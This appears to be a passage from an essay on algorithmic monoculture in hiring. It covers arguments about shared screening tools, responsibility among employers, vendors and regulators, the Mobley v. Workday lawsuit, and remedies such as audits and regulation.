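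But a shared bias can badly harm a group even if some of its members find work, and there is evidence of such a bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They varied the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair to signal race, gender and age. They also compared each model's base version with its post-trained version, which had been trained further to turn it from a text predictor into a usable assistant.

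Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. The base models shut out 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained ones shut out 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from the post-trained models agreeing more about qualifications. But all ten also favoured younger applicants, and they shut out 20.1% of those aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the share shut out ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

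The study can't show how many people would be jobless, because the models had to pick one applicant from every pair. But if employers followed these models, older people would make up a larger share of the jobless, even with the same number of jobs. Buying from ten different developers wouldn't prevent this, because all ten models favor younger applicants.

Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm seems to give each person a chance of being hired of either 0 or 1, whereas separate algorithms give most people a chance somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can be just as deterministic if the firms hire in a fixed order, and that a shared algorithm can include randomness.

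Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness requires giving everyone a chance. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part, since job candidates differ in merit and perhaps the best should simply get the jobs. Even if Broome is right, giving everyone a chance isn't always fairer than choosing the strongest candidate outright. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate comes closer to this than tossing a coin.

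That reply works well when one candidate is clearly better, but it is weak when candidates are about equally qualified, as Alice and Juan are. If each deserves a 50% chance, a coin toss gives them exactly that, while a fixed choice gives one of them a 100% chance and the other none, which is as far from 50% as possible. So the case for randomising is strongest when an employer can't reliably tell candidates apart.

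Finally, monoculture might leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose that jobs last a year and then everyone reapplies. Under polyculture, different people can get jobs if the firms hire in a different order, even if no ranking changes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will update its rankings as people gain credentials or experience, and that polyculture can also leave the same person jobless repeatedly. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one ranks the candidates Ada, Ben, Cal while the other ranks them Cal, Ben, Ada. Ben goes jobless, and he goes jobless again the next year if both firms reverse their rankings.

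The example shows that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover, but it doesn't show that monoculture and polyculture produce equal amounts of it. Hedden and Raghavan say a good algorithm would take recent job performance into account. Someone who was jobless last year has no recent performance to show, so updating the ranking could prolong their exclusion.

### When jobs and places are not fixed

The fixed-jobs reply depends on firms filling their vacancies, which may not happen if they all interview the same top scorers. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge such congestion as "a small caveat". Its size depends on whether firms can try again. Baek and colleagues' main model has only one round of interviews. When they let firms interview as many people as they need to reach a hiring target, firms that all pursue the top scorers can still reach it, but they need far more interviews than firms that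 spread out. In that case, congestion mostly wastes effort rather than reducing the number of people hired.

Hedden and Raghavan also assume that algorithms rank everyone and make the whole decision. Real screening is often cruder, as with the pass mark at pymetrics. But a pass mark doesn't necessarily reduce how many jobs get filled. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, an average position would still have about 1,400 applicants above the mark, surely enough to fill the vacancies. A pass mark reduces hiring only if it leaves an employer with too few acceptable candidates and the employer would rather leave a job empty than lower the mark.

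This is more likely to matter for loans. Two lenders with fixed pass marks leave more people without a loan if their decisions are identical than if they judge independently. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is roughly like hiring, because lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend. But a lender that sets its pass mark by the risk of default may prefer to put the money elsewhere rather than lower its standards. The analogy with hiring fails completely for a benefit that goes to everyone who meets the criteria. If every office that handles claims wrongly rejects the same person, that person loses the money and nobody else gains it. Hedden and Raghavan accept the general point. They give the example of film awards, where one actor can win them all, so juries that share a ranking would honour fewer people.

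The reply also leaves out the value of being considered by a person. Creel thinks someone has a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will look at their application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They concede that getting through the screen can give people confidence or interview practice, and might be good in itself. But they think it usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job, particularly someone who never finds out they got through.

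The playoff comparison suits an applicant who could have done better on the day, but it is less convincing for the Williams graduate, who can't change where they studied and doesn't know that it matters. Having a recruiter read an application can also change who gets the job, since the recruiter may notice what the software missed. The number of jobs doesn't determine how many applicants get a human reading, so monoculture can exclude more people from that stage.

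### Better judgments and untried candidates

Although Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion objection, they accept that polyculture can have an advantage in information. Their main evidence is a theorem by Peng and Garg about the quality of hires. Suppose that an applicant has true value *v* and that each evaluation adds random noise *X*. With *m* firms, the applicant gets a job if

Monoculture: *v* + *X* > *P*(mono)

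Polyculture: *v* + max(*X*₁, …, *Xₘ*) > *P*(poly)

where *P* is the pass mark that fills all the jobs. Under polyculture, everyone gets the benefit of their luckiest evaluation. As the number of firms grows, the luckiest evaluation becomes about equally lucky for everyone, so only true value separates the applicants. In the limit, the best applicants get all the jobs. Under monoculture, adding firms doesn't help, because there is still only one evaluation.

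This requires noise that is "maximum concentrating", meaning that the highest draw tends to fall closer to its expected value as the number of draws grows. Gaussian noise qualifies, as does other noise whose extremes are rarer than in an exponential distribution. When extreme errors are common enough, a few scores that are far too high determine who is hired instead, and in the limit polyculture hires at random. Even with Gaussian noise, the highest draw concentrates slowly. With 100 draws, its standard deviation is still about 43% of a single draw's.

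Hedden and Raghavan add that real evaluators often make the same mistakes. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Firms can also abandon a poor shared ranking, which limits the damage, as the price-of-anarchy result showed. And a shared algorithm could pool the separate judgments. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, averaging all the firms' separate scores produced the best hires. Letting each firm use its own score was a close second, and using a single noisy score for all firms was somewhat further behind. But Hedden and Raghavan admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

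Hedden and Raghavan find it more compelling to object that monoculture may explore too little. If the first few recruiters pass over a good candidate, a platform may stop showing that person to anyone, and nobody discovers the mistake. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) mention the problem briefly in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. Hedden and Raghavan develop it using multi-armed bandits, a standard model of choosing between options with unknown rewards.

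In the first simulation, 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options, each with an unknown probability of success. Everyone starts with the same few results from each option and picks whichever has the better average so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. The system fails if the combined results favor the worse option at the end.

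Polyculture failed less often than monoculture, and more groups meant fewer failures. Hedden and Raghavan prove that polyculture does better whenever the process runs for long enough. Suppose that, given the starting results, a group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option for good. Monoculture then fails 20% of the time in the long run. Three separate groups fail only if all three settle on the worse option, which happens 0.8% of the time. If at least one group settles on the better option, the combined results will show that it is better. But someone has to combine them, and until then the groups that settled on the worse option will keep choosing it.

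Hiring differs because two firms can't hire the same person, so some firms have to try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the best remaining candidate by their own estimates, and then everyone saw how all the hires had performed. Polyculture again did better. The people hired performed better, and an observer with all the information could better identify the best candidates at the end.

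Hedden and Raghavan conclude that polyculture strikes a better balance between trying new candidates and relying on proven ones. But polyculture started with more information, because each firm had its own five initial results for each candidate, while under monoculture all firms shared the same five. When a shared algorithm pooled all of the polyculture firms' initial results, it hired much better people than polyculture did, and the observer identified the best candidates about equally well in both cases. This suggests that much of polyculture's advantage came from the extra starting information rather than from more exploration.

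A shared algorithm can also explore on purpose, by giving extra credit to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman, who used data from a Fortune 500 company and found that such an algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality. Recruiters may not want to take a chance on a candidate so that others can learn from the result, but LinkedIn and most other large platforms already do some of this experimenting.

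## Who is responsible when each employer's choice is reasonable

Even if repeated rejection wrongs people, it may be hard to say who wronged them. Each employer chose a tool that suited it, and none decided to shut anyone out of the market. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no single entity is responsible for homogenization and that one organisation acting alone can't always fix it. Organisations may not want to fix it either, since they benefit from an accurate tool immediately, while the harm may take years to show.

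### What one employer can change

Suppose ten employers share a tool that rejects 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. The same 40% are then rejected everywhere. If one employer switches to an independent screen that also rejects 40%, only the people who fail both screens are rejected everywhere, which is 16% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4).

| Employers that leave the shared tool | Rejected by all ten, if the new screens are independent | Rejected by all ten, if the new screens are partly correlated |
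|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 16% | 28% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 13.7% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 1.6% |

If the screens are independent, the first employer to leave the shared tool gives 24% of all applicants a way through, more than all later departures combined. So an employer can't say that its choice makes no difference while all the others share the tool. But any of the ten could be the first to leave, and the calculation doesn't determine which one should.

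The last column assumes that each new screen gives the same result as the shared tool half the time and an independent result otherwise. An employer that switches vendors may get something closer to this, because language models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

An employer that stops using the shared algorithm may also screen less accurately. In the earlier example with Ada, Ben and Cal, a firm that gives it up loses accuracy, while its competitor benefits.

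If the number of jobs is fixed, an employer that leaves the shared tool helps applicants much less. Suppose ten employers each hire ten people from the same 1,000 applicants. When one employer leaves, 240 more people get past a screen somewhere. If that employer then hires at random from the 600 people it passes, about four of its ten hires will come from those 240. Those four take jobs that other applicants would have had, and 900 people are still not hired.

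### Employers, vendors and regulators

The employer is the obvious candidate for responsibility, because it makes the decision and can stop using the tool. It might reply that its competitors would carry on regardless. The political theorist Dennis Thompson considered excuses like this in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for the result of a policy when many officials contributed to it. Thompson argued that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance, even if somebody else would have done the same. He rejected the views that responsibility simply belongs to whoever is in charge and that it belongs only to the group as a whole.

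By this standard, an employer can't excuse itself by pointing to its competitors, but it may be able to claim ignorance, since it knows whom it rejected but not how those people fared elsewhere. This excuse is weaker for a company that knows its vendor serves most of the industry, because it could ask the vendor what happens to its rejected applicants.

The vendor is in a better position to know than any one employer, because it built whatever its clients' screens have in common and may hold records that link one person's applications to different employers. It could also give its clients different models of equal accuracy, which no client could arrange alone. But a vendor builds what its clients ask for, may not learn whom they hire, and doesn't see applications to employers that use its rivals. The developer of a foundation model may not even know that anyone uses the model to screen applicants.

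Only a regulator can make every employer change at once, so that none loses by going first. It can also order competing vendors to hand over comparable records. Bommasani and colleagues think regulation may be necessary for similar reasons. But a regulator that could fix the problem didn't necessarily cause it, and it can hardly act until someone has shown that the problem exists.

### Responsibility without blame

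Perhaps everyone who takes part is responsible. The philosopher Iris Marion Young defended a similar view in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't find another she can afford near her job. No landlord or letting agent mistreats her, yet she faces homelessness. Under Young's "social connection model", people who contribute to an unjust outcome through ordinary, accepted behaviour aren't to blame for it, but they share a responsibility to change it. They can meet that responsibility only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

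Applied to hiring, this model would assign the most responsibility to vendors and large employers, because they have power and benefit from the current system. Applicants would also have some responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in changing it. They could, for example, pool their records of where they applied and what happened.

The model's weakness is that nothing happens to people who ignore their responsibility. In the book's foreword, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep failing to act eventually deserve blame.

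There may also be no wrong for anyone to be responsible for. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some people deserve to be rejected everywhere, such as those who apply to be lawyers without having passed the bar exam. And if Hedden and Raghavan are right that monoculture leaves no more people jobless than polyculture does, it is unclear what anyone has done wrong, apart from any discrimination.

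Young's model doesn't settle this, because it assumes that an outcome is unjust. It may even support Hedden and Raghavan's argument. If people go jobless because there are too few jobs, the people best placed to help them would be those who can create jobs rather than those who buy screening software.

### Mobley v. Workday

A U.S. lawsuit is testing whether applicants can hold a vendor legally responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company. His complaint alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that they incorporate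 assessments from pymetrics, the vendor in the 2026 hiring study.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. But the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to sue Workday on that basis. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can count as an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of hiring, such as deciding whom to reject.

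Lin asked Workday about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers that use it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty. The company that makes the spreadsheet software isn't responsible, because the software only carries out the employer's rule.

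The ruling also treated repeated rejection as evidence. Normally a court can infer little from one person's failure to get one job. Lin reasoned that because Workday was the common factor, Mobley's rejections were like a single employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics. This was enough for a claim of disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

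At that stage the court had to treat Mobley's allegations as true. His rejections are weak evidence of what Workday's tools do, because most job applications fail. If each application had an independent 3% chance of leading to an interview, about 5% of people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers.

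In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but didn't recommend. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin found that the applicants still had enough in common because they had all allegedly been subject to one policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. The standard at this stage was low, and Workday could challenge the decision after the parties exchanged evidence.

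Lin also explained that applicants who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice don't have to show that they would otherwise have got the job, only that the practice denied them the chance to compete on equal terms. This weakens the fixed-jobs argument in court, because discrimination can deny someone a fair chance even if the same number of people would be jobless without it. Applicants seeking damages may have to show more.

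The order also shows how much a vendor may be able to find out. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. The company hosts the applicants' data and can see which customers have turned on AI features. Its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed those classes on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age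 group, so that its members would have to sue individually. The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Workday's main argument is that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. If those numbers are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features. That undermines the idea that Workday was the common factor, since employers can use the same platform without using the same screening features. But it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Most applications fail with or without AI, so a better test would compare the two groups' rejection rates for similar applicants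 and jobs.

### Why repeated rejection is not illegal in itself

Even if Mobley wins, employers and vendors will still be free to reject the same person repeatedly. A disparate impact claim requires a significant disparity for a protected group, a specific practice, and evidence that the practice caused the disparity. Suppose the tool that the ten employers share rejects 40% of every race, sex and age group, and 40% of people with and without disabilities. All ten employers reject the same 40% of applicants, but none of those applicants can point to a disparity. If the tool instead rejects 60% of applicants over forty and 30% of everyone else, the older applicants may have a claim even if only one employer uses it.

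American law generally lets private employers reject people for bad reasons, as long as those reasons aren't prohibited. Creel and Hellman object to the combined effect of many rejections under shared screening, which matters legally only if it falls on a protected group. Treating Workday as the employers' agent doesn't change this, because it makes the vendor liable for discrimination, not for turning the same people away too often. A law against repeated rejection would have to specify how many rejections are too many and who would be liable when each one was lawful on its own.

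Even the existing protection is uncertain. Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. A 2025 executive order, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss in the 2026 hiring study, also put the whole theory of disparate impact under scrutiny, though it doesn't repeal the statutes Mobley relies on.

### Remedies and who pays for them

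Vendors and employers do most of the work in an audit. In the 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues recommend checking each position separately, because pooled figures can hide discrimination. If a vendor recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could look the same. They calculate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have received recommendations if each group's rate had matched that of the most-selected group in positions with adverse impact. But small positions may have too few applicants to test, and some positions will fail by chance when an auditor tests hundreds. Correcting for these chance failures lowered the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

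New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the city's guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that employers can decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but a state audit in December 2025 found enforcement ineffective. Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That rule doesn't address rejections that are lawful when considered individually.

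The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and divides responsibility for them between vendors and employers. Vendors must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and monitor how their systems perform after sale. Employers must provide human oversight and tell applicants that they use such a system. The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't specifically require anyone to count how often different employers reject the same person, although a vendor could do so as part of its monitoring.

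Measuring repeated rejection requires linking a person's applications across employers. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that privacy rules can make this difficult or impossible. It was possible in the 2026 study because pymetrics gave every applicant a unique ID and agreed that it could not edit or veto the research. Other vendors have little reason to volunteer, so the researchers want policymakers to require more transparency and give independent researchers new ways to get data. These measures would reveal the problem but not fix it. Employers could keep their tools, but vendors would lose some secrecy and applicants would face some privacy risk.

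According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman go further and suggest making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. In the ten-employer example, a rule that no tool may serve more than half of the employers would cut the share of people rejected everywhere from 40% to 16%, the same as if one employer stopped using the shared tool on its own. A limit of one-fifth would cut it to about 1%. Both figures assume that the tools are independent, which they may not be if they use the same foundation model. The rule would force some employers to use a tool they think is worse.

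Employers can randomise without coordinating, but choosing at random between two equally accurate models, as Creel and Hellman propose, helps only applicants on whom the models disagree. If the two models in the ten-employer example were independent and each rejected 40% of people, both would reject about 16%, who would still fail everywhere. Alternatively, each employer could have someone read a random 5% of the applications that the shared tool rejects. With 1,000 applicants, each employer would read 20 extra applications, and the share of people whose application nobody reads would fall from 40% to 24%. Every employer that takes part would have to contribute, mostly in recruiters' time.

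In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. They argue that no set of algorithms should severely limit anyone's access to opportunity, and that the most severe bottlenecks should be the priority. Other ways into an occupation could help someone whom every screen rejects, even if the screens don't change. But employers, schools and public bodies would have to create those routes, and each could reasonably wait for the others to start.
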